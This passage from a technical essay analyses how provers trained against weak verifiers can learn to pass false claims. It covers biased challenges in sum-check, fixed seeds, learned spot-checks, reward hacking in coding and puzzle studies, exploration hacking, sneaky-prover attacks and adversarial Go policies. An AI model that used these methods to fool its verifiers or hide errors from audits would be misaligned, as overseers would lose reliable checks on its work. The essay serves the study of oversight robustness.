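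In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found that training raised the probability of one two-token response opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in one model (a factor of about 5) and of another from 0.04 to 0.58 in a second model (a factor of about 15). These factors are weak evidence about rare outputs, because a probability that starts at 0.14 can grow only about sevenfold before it reaches 1.

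Training could also make a flaw more common by favouring an opening that leads to it. Forcing the first model to begin with its two tokens raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 42% to 78%, with no training. Suppose a flaw appears in 1% of the responses that begin a certain way, and the starting model begins that way once in 10,000 responses. The flaw then has a probability of one in a million. If training favours that opening because it improves accuracy, the flaw's rate could approach 1% before the flaw itself has been rewarded.

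The protection implied by a reported KL divergence depends on whether the figure is per response or per token. In a successful run described in *Closing the Loop* (2026), the divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084. If 0.084 nats is the figure for whole responses, a flaw that the starting model exploits in one response in a million would be exploited in at most about 1% of responses after training. If it is an average per token, the total over 500 tokens would be 42 nats, three times what it takes to exploit the flaw every time.

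A developer could impose a cap when sampling by replacing any response whose ratio exceeds $C$ with one from the starting model. The flaw's probability would then be at most $(C+1)e$. But if good responses have also become a million times as likely, a cap low enough to make this bound useful would discard most of them.

### What the starting model has to be like

Using the bound $Ce$ requires a value for $e$, which is hard to estimate from samples when it is this small. An estimate for one starting model may also be wrong for the next. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

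The distribution of prompts must also stay the same. If a kind of false claim becomes $K$ times as common in use, the cap on its contribution to the error rises to $KCe$. In a conversation, each prompt also includes the prover's own earlier messages. If each message can become at most 10 times as likely, a deception that takes six messages can become up to a million times as likely. According to MIRI's announcement, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

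Most importantly, the starting model must not be deceptive, because a prover that stays close to it keeps its faults. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which six models were trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which exploited a flaw in the test program. Two of the six began to exploit the flaw within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. If a habit appears in 1.2% of a model's outputs, a $C$ of only about 83 is enough for it to appear in all of them.

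Training a model to imitate honest people does not guarantee a small $e$ either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the people never lie, but their imitator lies with a tiny probability because it can't rule lying out. A policy identical to the imitator then has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

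Their main theorem concerns an idealised Bayesian imitator in a situation unlike any it has seen. Some policy then earns nearly the maximum reward, and its KL divergence from the imitator depends mainly on how briefly the goal and the new situation can be described. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new situations keep turning up. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, but when Cohen and colleagues trained one with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty, it exploited the same weakness. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

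## What happens when the prover learns which questions the verifier asks?

A prover that trains against the same verifier for thousands of episodes will learn which questions tend to come up. This doesn't weaken the guarantee of a sound protocol, which already holds against provers that know the distribution of the verifier's questions. The prover only must not know the *next* question until it has committed itself.

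A prover that learns the questions undermines only a verifier that relied on the prover not knowing them. Some verifiers ask the same questions every time and depend on keeping them secret. Others follow a protocol that calls for uniformly random questions but draw them unevenly, so the theorem's error bound does not apply to them.

### A challenge that the prover can aim at

The sum-check protocol shows how much an uneven draw can cost. It is the main ingredient in the proof that interactive proofs reach all of PSPACE. The verifier wants to know the sum of a polynomial over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1, which is too many terms to add up. All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field, here the numbers 0 to 100 with remainders after division by 101. Each round deals with one variable:

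1. The prover claims that the sum is $H$. It sends a polynomial $s(X)$ of degree at most 2, supposedly the sum over all the other variables with this one left open as $X$.
2. The verifier checks that $s(0) + s(1) = H$.
3. The verifier picks a challenge $r$ from the field, and the next round starts from the smaller claim that the remaining sum is $s(r)$.

Let $p(X)$ be the true polynomial. If $H$ is wrong, $s$ must differ from $p$, because otherwise step 2 would fail. The difference $s - p$ has degree at most 2, so it is zero at no more than two points. If $r$ is one of them, then $s(r) = p(r)$, the next claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly from there. With a uniform challenge, this happens with probability at most 2/101, or about 2%.

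Now suppose the verifier picks 7 or 42 with a total probability of 40%. The prover can send

$$s(X) = p(X) + c\,(X-7)(X-42),$$

which agrees with the truth at both favoured values. It must still pass step 2, so the added terms at $X=0$ and $X=1$ have to make up the difference between the claimed sum and the true one. They add up to $c\,(7 \cdot 42 + 6 \cdot 41) = 540c$, which is $35c$ in this field. If the claimed sum is 1 too high, $c = 26$ works, because $35 \cdot 26 = 910 = 9 \cdot 101 + 1$. The false claim then survives the round 40% of the time.

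Nearly any other pair of favoured values would also work. For a pair $a$ and $b$, the prover can find a suitable $c$ unless $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$ is zero in the field, which happens for only 49 of the 5,050 pairs. Over five such rounds, the prover gets at least one favoured challenge with probability $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%, compared with at most 10% if the challenges were uniform.

The theorem is still correct. When the draw is uneven, the error in one round is at most the total probability of the two most likely values. A developer who knew the real distribution could have calculated this bound in advance.

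Training would also find this weakness far more easily than a one-in-a-million flaw. A prover that picks the two points of agreement at random includes a favoured value about 4% of the time. If the verifier picks each favoured value with probability 20%, a polynomial that covers one of them passes about 21% of the time, compared with about 1% for a polynomial that covers neither, so the policy can learn one favoured value first and then the other.

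### When the coins are fully predictable

A prover that can predict every challenge can choose a false polynomial that matches the true one at the challenge points, and so always pass the verifier's checks. In the graph protocol, it needs no algebra because it already knows which graph the verifier picked.

If the prover can predict the verifier's coins, any interactive proof reduces to a fixed written one. The verifier's messages then depend only on the prover's, so the prover can work out the whole conversation beforehand and send it as a single document, which the verifier checks without randomness. If the verifier would accept such a document for a false claim, soundness fails. Otherwise, every true claim has a short certificate, which puts the problem in NP. In the graph protocol, soundness fails because a list of twenty correct answers exists for every pair of graphs, including pairs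 that are the same.

Training code can accidentally let the prover learn the verifier's questions. Programs usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, whose output follows entirely from a starting number called the seed. If the training code sets the same seed whenever a given problem comes up, the verifier asks the same questions each time.

If the verifier's seed is fixed, exactly one of the $2^{20}$ possible strings of answers to a false claim passes in the twenty-round graph protocol. A prover guessing blindly finds that string after about a million attempts and can then use it every time, so an error that depended on the verifier's coins has become a repeatable flaw. If the verifier also stops at the first wrong answer and the prover can see where, each failure reveals one correct answer, and the prover learns the whole string after at most twenty failures.

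### Fixed and redrawn spot-checks

Suppose a verifier has time to check only 50 of a proof's 1,000 steps. If it always checks the same 50, a prover can learn which ones they are by falsifying a different step in each episode and seeing whether the verifier rejects the proof. After at most 1,000 episodes, the prover can falsify any of the other 950 steps without being caught.

A less thorough search also works. If the prover corrupts 50 steps at random, there is a 7.2% chance that none of them is on the list, so it needs about 14 attempts on average to find a set of 50 false steps that will pass every time.

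If the verifier draws a new random set of 50 different steps for each proof, a proof with 50 false steps also passes 7.2% of the time, or 7.7% if the verifier may draw the same step twice. But earlier verdicts no longer help the prover, because every set of 50 false steps is equally likely to pass.

Redrawing the questions helps only against proofs with many false steps. A single false step escapes detection 95% of the time, and in most arguments one false step is enough to reach a false conclusion. If the policy can't write an honest proof, the reward favours confining the falsehood to as few steps as possible. The robust protocols of Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid this by covering only computations in which a false result requires many wrong answers.

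### Secret questions and reused holdout sets

If the verifier draws a list of 50 steps at random and keeps it secret, the list works as well as a fresh one the first time. It works less well with reuse, because each verdict reveals something about the list. Statisticians have the same problem with holdout sets, the data they keep out of training to test a model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that a holdout score is a valid estimate only if the model is independent of the holdout data. A model is no longer independent once an analyst has used earlier holdout scores to build it.

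A prover needs very little information about the verifier's questions to score misleadingly well on them. Suppose someone submits 500 sets of random yes-or-no answers to 500 held-out questions and learns only whether each set scored above or below half. They flip every answer in the sets that scored below half, then take a majority vote on each question. The combined answers will be right on about 79% of the held-out questions but only about half of any new ones.

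Dwork and colleagues limit the damage by counting how many different histories an analyst could have seen. The same argument applies to a verifier with secret, fixed questions. Suppose any given false proof passes with probability at most $\beta$ over the original draw of the questions. After $k$ verdicts there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, and each leads the prover to some next proof, so that proof passes with probability at most

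$$2^k \beta.$$

For the spot-check, $\beta$ is 0.072 if the proof has 50 false steps, and the bound exceeds 1 after four verdicts. For the twenty-round graph protocol, with $\beta = 2^{-20}$, the bound reaches 1 after twenty verdicts.

The bound is much better when nearly every verdict is the same. Before the first acceptance, the only possible history is a string of rejections, so the chance that any of the first $k$ false proofs passes is at most $k\beta$. If the verifier reveals only its verdicts, a secret seed for the graph protocol could be used for 1,000 attempts with at most a 0.1% chance that any false proof passes, but it couldn't be relied on for a training run with ten million attempts.

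Dwork and colleagues also give an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets an analyst reuse a holdout set more times. The analyst submits a measurement made on the training data. If the holdout data roughly agree, Thresholdout reports only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns an estimate with noise added. The number of measurements it can check grows exponentially with the number of holdout examples, $n$, as long as the number of overfitted measurements grows no faster than $n^2$.

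Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about $n^2$ questions from an adversary who knows the data distribution and adapts to the answers. So secret questions can be reused for a while, but a long training run may well exhaust them.

### How random are language models' choices?

Fresh questions need a source of randomness, and when the verifier is a language model, its own choices can be far from random. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for random choices, 200 times for each kind. It gave 42 in 78% of calls for a whole number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls.

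If a sum-check verifier drew its challenges this way, a false polynomial that agreed with the true one at 42 would go undetected at least 78% of the time. In the graph protocol, a cheating prover could always name the graph that goes with heads. It would pass each round with probability 85% and all twenty with probability about 4%, instead of one in a million. If the flips were independent, it would take about 85 rounds to bring the error back down to one in a million.

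More recent models have the same weakness. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choices between equally good options. Models picked their favoured option up to 97% of the time, when an even split would have been 25%. These tests were run with step-by-step reasoning switched off, but reasoning doesn't seem to fix the problem. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found strong biases both with and without reasoning, and changing the sampling temperature didn't remove them.

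Gu and colleagues also calculated how much a bias of this kind would help an attacker. They told three Gemini models to protect four servers from an adaptive attacker by inspecting one server on each request, chosen at random with equal probabilities. An attacker who knows the inspection frequencies attacks the server inspected least often. Uniform inspection is the best possible defense, and the attack succeeds 75% of the time against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one of the same two servers in 99.7% of its inspections, so the attack would succeed 99.9% of the time. The best of the three models would have let through 96.6% of attacks.

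Much of the bias comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed models' answer probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. In all 15 comparable pairs of models, the probabilities were less uniform after the model was trained to follow instructions. For one small Google model choosing from 1 to 30, the distance from a uniform distribution rose from 0.135 to 0.966, close to the maximum. Jang and colleagues found that one open model's errors grew at each stage of post-training, including reinforcement learning.

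Ansari found that models' favourite numbers differ, except in small ranges where most pick 3 or 7, so an attacker can't assume that a verifier's favourite is 42. Coronado-Blázquez (2025) had earlier found, in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, that the favourites also vary with the language of the prompt. But a prover that trains against one verifier has many chances to learn that verifier's favourites.

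Human overseers aren't reliably random either. Ansari cites pooled surveys that asked 1,770 people for the first digit that came to mind, and 28.4% chose 7. An overseer who checks whichever steps come to mind probably favours some steps too.

None of these studies trained a prover to exploit the bias, and Gu and colleagues calculated their attacker's success from the measured frequencies. Picking a number is also much simpler than writing a probing question about an argument. A model's free-form questions could be more varied than its number choices, or they could vary in wording but be just as predictable in substance.

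### Policies trained on fixed questions

Several experiments have trained policies against verifiers with fixed questions, with mixed results. The most careful, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), used Python programming tasks from MBPP, a public collection. Each task comes with about three tests, and a wrong program that passes them once passes them every time. A later extension of MBPP adds about 105 tests per task.

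Zhang trained two sets of policies on the same 250 tasks, starting from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. He rewarded one set on the original tests and the other on the additional ones. Each set had five random seeds and 400 steps of GRPO, with no KL penalty. The policies trained on the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward in training. On held-out tasks, scored with the additional tests, they ended 0.20 points behind the others, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. Both sets improved on the starting model.

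The extra reward therefore produced no measurable gain in ability, but the policies don't seem to have learned the tests either. Among the programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests, about the same share were wrong at the end of training as at the start. About half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones were actually wrong, and most of the others failed because the additional tests were faulty. Sampling 16 programs per task from the model before training predicted fairly well which tasks would leak reward. On the task with the most persistent leak, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different, so the policy hadn't settled on a trick. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding of no growth over 800 steps, which comes from a follow-up with two other models. For one of those models, the follow-up could easily have missed a modest increase.

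Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle describes some trains and states which go east, and the model has to find the rule. If train 0 has a red car and goes east while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier tests a rule by applying it to the same trains, so a model can pass by listing the labels, as in "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west".

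Helff and colleagues counted such answers by applying each rule again after renaming all the trains and cars, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano listed names on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 mini never did so at its lowest reasoning setting, but did so more than 80 times in 1,000 puzzles at its highest. The older models GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, although they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

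They then tested this by training two copies of an open 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps. With the ordinary verifier, the policy's reward began to exceed its reward on the renamed puzzles around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one training run with each verifier, but the difference is large.

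The puzzles gave the policy two advantages that the programming tasks did not. The prompt stated which trains go east, so it contained both the verifier's questions and the answers. Listing labels also works on every puzzle, whereas the leaks in the programming tests differ from task to task. The models and tasks differ in other ways too, so neither explanation is certain.

A policy can also learn what *kind* of question to expect. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the study of medical answers in which a weak judge gave more and more undeserved credit, used a fixed list of criteria for each prompt. The undeserved credit grew on test prompts the policy had never trained on, so memorising individual lists can't explain it. The policy had learned general habits that the judge rewarded, such as meeting half of a two-part requirement, leaving a required claim implicit, or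 staying on topic without making the specific point.

Drawing new criteria of the same kind for each episode might not have helped, though the study didn't test this. Even a stronger judge didn't make up for what the criteria left out. Gupta and Joshi report that, on 78.4% of prompts, judges who weren't shown the criteria preferred the starting model's answers to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

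### Outside randomness

The easiest fix is to have an ordinary program choose the question, using a random number from the operating system, and pass it to the language model. If the model has to choose the question itself, the program can at least supply the random number. Gu and colleagues gave models a random number between 0 and 1 and asked them to use it to choose one of ten digits. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this with no detectable bias.

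Letting the model write its own code to draw numbers is riskier. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the models' code usually set no seed, and the environment running it seems to have used the same hidden seed each time, which made the supposedly random choices deterministic. Telling the models to use the current time as the seed fixed this for Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models didn't always follow the instruction. Calls made almost simultaneously could still produce biased results. A prover that knows roughly when the verifier runs might also be able to guess a time-based seed.

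Choosing questions at random won't catch a kind of false proof that no question on the list would expose. A language model that writes its questions freely may not have a list to draw from. The developer could have it write many questions and pick among them at random, but the model's tendencies would still determine which questions are on the list.

### Questions after commitment

If the prover learns, before writing the proof, which 50 steps the verifier will check, it needs to get only those 50 right, even if the verifier drew them at random. The verifier should therefore receive the whole proof, or a hash that commits the prover to it, before drawing the questions. Committing the prover to its proof doesn't help a verifier that uses a fixed list, because a prover that learned the list in earlier episodes knows it before committing.

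The renaming test of Helff and colleagues works on this principle, since the model must fix its rule before the verifier changes the names. But renaming leaves colours and other attributes unchanged, so a policy could learn to list a full description of each eastbound train instead of its name. The list would pass as long as no westbound train fitted one of the descriptions. Testing the rule on new trains, generated after the model has answered, would catch many of these lists.

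Commitment is also weaker for ordinary prose than for numbers or formal proofs. If a prover has committed to the sentence "the company suffered substantial losses", the hash proves that the words haven't changed, but the prover can still wait for the question before deciding what "substantial" meant.

### Held-out checks

A developer can also keep some questions out of the reward and use them only for measurement. Zhang's comparison depended on this, because the training reward alone would have made the policies trained on the original tests look better. Held-out questions can show that a policy has learned its verifier's questions, but they don't prevent this.

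Scores on held-out problems become less reliable once the developer acts on them. Suppose a developer tests 100 models on the same 500 held-out problems, and each has a true success rate of 50%. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best of them will score about 56% by chance. Stopping training when the held-out score peaks, or adjusting the verifier until the score improves, has a similar effect.

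Machine-learning competitions face this problem with their public leaderboards. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose an algorithm that reveals less by repeating a participant's best score so far unless a new submission improves on it enough. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that still overfits badly when the holdout set is small, because the best score reveals too much. The paper proposes reporting an estimate from a random resample of the holdout data instead of the actual score.

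Holdout sets are likely to be small where an expert has to mark every answer by hand. It may then be worth keeping part of the set unused until the developer has chosen the final model. In the example with 100 models, testing the apparent winner on 500 fresh problems would show that it solves about half.

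## What does it show if training never produced a successful liar?

A developer trains a prover against a weak verifier, and by the end of the run nobody has found a false claim that the verifier accepted. There are three possible explanations:

- No successful lie exists. The verifier would reject any false proof of these claims, whoever wrote it.
- A successful lie exists, but the policy never wrote it during training.
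- The model is able to write a successful lie, but it didn't do so under the conditions of this run.

If no successful lie exists, the developer can replace the prover without risk. If one exists but training missed it, a longer run or a different random seed may find it. In the judge experiments of Li, Wu and Liu, some seeds led to collapse and others didn't. If the model can already lie successfully but didn't do so in training, a different prompt may be enough to elicit the lie. Egashira and colleagues' instruction-trained model, for example, never wrote "python", although it was able to. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) study the further possibility that a model deliberately avoids certain outputs to influence its own training.

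Ruling out a missed lie would take a guarantee that the policy explores every strategy, which an ordinary training run doesn't have.

### Untried lies and the gradient

The trainer estimates the gradient from the policy's own responses, so a lie that the policy never writes has no effect on the estimate. Training therefore proceeds the same way whether that lie would fool the verifier every time or never.

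If the verifier rejects every proof of a false claim, even the lies that the policy tried have an advantage of zero, so the policy gets no practice at lying from them. Ten million rejected lies are then samples from policies that training shaped on other claims, where the verifier did accept something. This record shows that the verifier withstood many attempts, but not that it withstood a policy optimised to fool it.

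Training's failure to produce a successful liar is stronger evidence that the verifier is sound if the verifier gives scores between 0 and 1 and the trainer uses them as rewards. The policy can then learn to replace a lie that scores 0.2 with one that scores 0.4, so training pushes it towards a successful lie before it has written one.

### What 10,000 clean trials prove

A policy with error $\varepsilon$ has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of producing no successful lie in $n$ independent trials. For $n = 10{,}000$, this probability falls below 5% once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.03%, so a developer who sees no successful lies in 10,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the policy's error is below that level. In general the limit is about $3/n$. Showing with the same confidence that the error is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a successful lie.

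This limit applies only to the policy that produced the trials, on prompts from the same distribution. The details of the test matter too:

- If the 10,000 trials come from a training run, the policy was changing all the time, and the limit applies to its average error over the run. A policy whose error jumped to 1% for the last 100 trials would still leave a clean record 37% of the time.
- If the trials are 100 attempts at each of 100 prompts, they say little about other prompts. Even if the policy always succeeds in lying on 1% of prompts, a random set of 100 contains none of them 37% of the time.
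- If the person checking the results misses half of the successful lies, the limit doubles to 0.06%.

The trials don't show whether the verifier would reject false claims from another policy. A policy that answers every false claim with "I can't prove this" will never get one accepted, even by a verifier that would accept any other answer. So the next version of the model, or a copy trained for one more day, needs its own test.

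### Successful lies that nobody recognises

In the discussion so far, someone could tell when a lie had succeeded. In ordinary training nobody checks the proofs that the verifier accepts, so a successful lie is recorded as a success. Moya and colleagues analyse what can happen in that case, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct response and that training follows the exact gradient.

Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then $p(1-q)$. The reward depends only on $p$, so nothing in it holds $q$ down. If $p$ rises from 50% to 80% while $q$ rises from 10% to 50%, the reward improves by 30 percentage points, but the share of correct responses falls from 45% to 40%. If $q$ had risen only to 40%, the share of correct responses would have grown to 48%. Proposition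 3.1 states that a training run goes through a period of rising reward and falling correctness if and only if, at some moment,

$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}.$$

The left side is the rate at which the policy loses correct responses because the accepted ones are getting worse, and the right side is the rate at which it gains correct responses because the verifier accepts more.

The outcome can depend on where training starts. In a small simulated task, correctness rose with the reward when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout.

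Three further results concern what a developer can learn from the training record, meaning the prompts, the responses, the verdicts and anything computed from them, including the gradients. Proposition 4.1 compares two worlds with the same verifier, starting model and random seed. Every accepted response is correct in one world, while some are wrong in the other. In both worlds, the model writes the same first response, the verifier gives the same verdict and the trainer makes the same update, so every later step is the same too. The two records are therefore identical, and a monitor that reads only the record must raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither.

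Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't help to pick them out. By Proposition 4.2, for any monitor and any accepted response, the facts could be such that the monitor mislabels that response at least half the time, and still be consistent with all the verdicts. Proposition 4.3 extends this to corrections based only on the record. None can guarantee that accepted errors become rarer while correct responses do not, because the same correction would do the opposite if the two groups were swapped.

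These results rule out guarantees that hold for every possible truth, so they need not apply when a developer has outside knowledge of the task. Suppose the record shows that the verifier accepted two different answers to an arithmetic problem. A developer who knows the problem has only one right answer can tell that at least one of them is wrong, but a monitor without that knowledge could not.

Audits supply such knowledge directly. In an audit, a person or a better verifier determines whether an accepted response is correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to add a correction to each update that lowers the probability of the errors the audits found. They first remove any part of the correction that would change the growth of total acceptance, so at that moment any probability it removes from accepted errors must go to correct responses. Theorem 5.1 guarantees that the share of errors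 shrinks whenever the correction is stronger than the pressure from the verifier's reward, assuming that the audits cover every accepted error the policy writes.

Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, which had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and earlier digits wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted response in training, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

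The result for partial audits is encouraging, but the errors were easy to find. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on a mixture in which 30% of the examples exploited the verifier. If only one accepted response in 10,000 were wrong, 100 random audits would have about a 1% chance of finding any errors. By the $3/n$ rule, a developer who audits 10,000 random accepted responses from a fixed policy and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of the policy's accepted responses are wrong.

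### Failures too rare to sample

Plain testing soon requires too many trials to be practical. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ as too small for plain testing to estimate. By the $3/n$ rule, bounding a probability at $10^{-9}$ would take three billion trials without a failure.

Testing one answer per prompt also underestimates how many prompts a model can fail on. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. One of these, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Similarly, a prover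 could look honest on most claims and still write a successful lie about many of them once in a few thousand attempts.

Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with importance sampling. They draw responses from a modified model $\mu$ that misbehaves more often and correct for the difference. Applied to a prover, with $a(y)$ again the probability that the verifier accepts a false proof $y$, the method uses the identity

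$$\varepsilon(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,a(y)\right].$$

If the modified model writes a certain lie 10% of the time and the original writes it once in 100,000 responses, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a success. Angell and colleagues made their modified models by shifting the original's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain testing, and with 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. But if the modified model hardly ever writes the kind of lie the original would write, the estimate will usually be too low, and you can't tell this from the samples.

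Another method searches for rare failures in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) ranks responses by severity, keeps the prompts that led to the worst ones, and generates similar prompts to look for something worse. If one in ten prompts at each level reaches the next, the sixth level corresponds to one prompt in a million, yet the tester only has to estimate probabilities of about 10%. The method needs a graded measure of how close a response came to failing, and a verifier that only accepts or rejects doesn't provide one. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to overlong and repetitive answers, and their probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, not ordinary use.

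In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. They found that $-\ln Q(n)$ tends to shrink as a power of $n$, so they fit that curve to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it. For example, if $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000, $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in $n$. The forecast probability is then about 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

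They tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low.

The forecasts assume that the queries in deployment resemble those in the test, and Jones and colleagues note that attackers may adapt to the model. The method applies to a fixed model, so it can't predict what further training would do. It is also hard to apply to a prover with a clean record. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one specific harmful output. A developer can do this only for a lie that is already known. If the developer samples proofs instead and the verifier rejects them all, every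 estimate is zero and there is no curve to fit.

### Provers trained to lie

A developer can search for successful lies by training a prover, the attacker, to get false claims accepted. The attacker's error, like any trained prover's, can't exceed the worst-case error, so training an attacker can give a lower bound on the worst-case error but never an upper one. If the attacker gets 30% of false claims accepted, the worst-case error is at least about 30%, allowing for chance in the measurement. If it never succeeds, the worst-case error could still be anything from 0 to 1. A successful attack also doesn't show that an ordinary prover would behave the same way. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others because it searched in the wrong place or got stuck.

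*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attempt with small neural networks. In one of its two tasks, a 10-by-10 image contains a red or a blue plus sign, and the verifier has to name its colour. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so the prover tells it where to look. The prover always argues for the same colour, whichever is in the image. For comparison, Anil and colleagues trained a second verifier with a prover that always argued for the right answer.

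They then froze both verifiers and attacked them, first by training the prover further and then by optimising its messages directly. The verifier that had trained with an untrustworthy prover scored 1.0 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second. The other verifier had never been fooled in training, but only because its helpful prover had never lied, and it scored 0 against both attacks. The paper labels these scores both "precision" and "specificity", but the zeros make sense only as specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, because the verifiers still accepted every true claim.

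Even the perfect scores do not prove soundness. Anil and colleagues note that there may be hard-to-find false proofs that the verifier would accept.

Kirchner and colleagues brought the idea to language models three years later, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. Each round of their training had two phases:

1. They trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
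2. They trained a new prover against that verifier by reinforcement learning. A prompt assigned it either the helpful role or the sneaky one, in which it had to write convincing wrong solutions.

A solution with a below-average score received a fixed penalty in either role, so the sneaky prover's solutions had to be convincing as well as wrong. In the first few rounds, its wrong solutions eventually scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. In later rounds, it needed more training steps to reach such scores.

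The helpful and sneaky provers shared one set of weights, which might have held the sneaky one back. Kirchner and colleagues therefore also trained separate attackers with three different rewards and counted the steps until each succeeded. For two of the rewards, success meant that 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and these scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct solutions. The third attacker was rewarded only for the verifier's score and succeeded once fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct.

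Larger verifiers generally resisted attack better. After the initial round, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. However, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover so similar to the verifier can easily predict its mistakes, although poorly chosen training settings may also be to blame.

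The sneaky solutions also became subtler. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single wrong step in translating the problem into an equation. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution caught fewer of the later ones, but this was a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete. An attack that hasn't succeeded after 8,000 steps might succeed later, since an attacker's success rate can stay flat for most of a run and then jump. Their criteria also use averages, so a verifier can meet them and still give high scores to some wrong solutions. The method is harder to apply where nobody has the right answers, because rewarding the sneaky role requires knowing which solutions are wrong.

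### The holes in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence that a clean record can mean little. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Self-play tests a program against an opponent with the same tendencies and weaknesses. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as anyone knows, none had exploited a serious weakness.

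Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze the Go program KataGo and trained attackers to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their first attacker, trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, won 99.9% of games against a version that chose moves without searching ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A later attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. Although this attacker loses to amateurs, it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a search setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans.

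Defenders have since tried several remedies. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested them with new attackers. The table combines results from both papers and gives KataGo's search setting where known.

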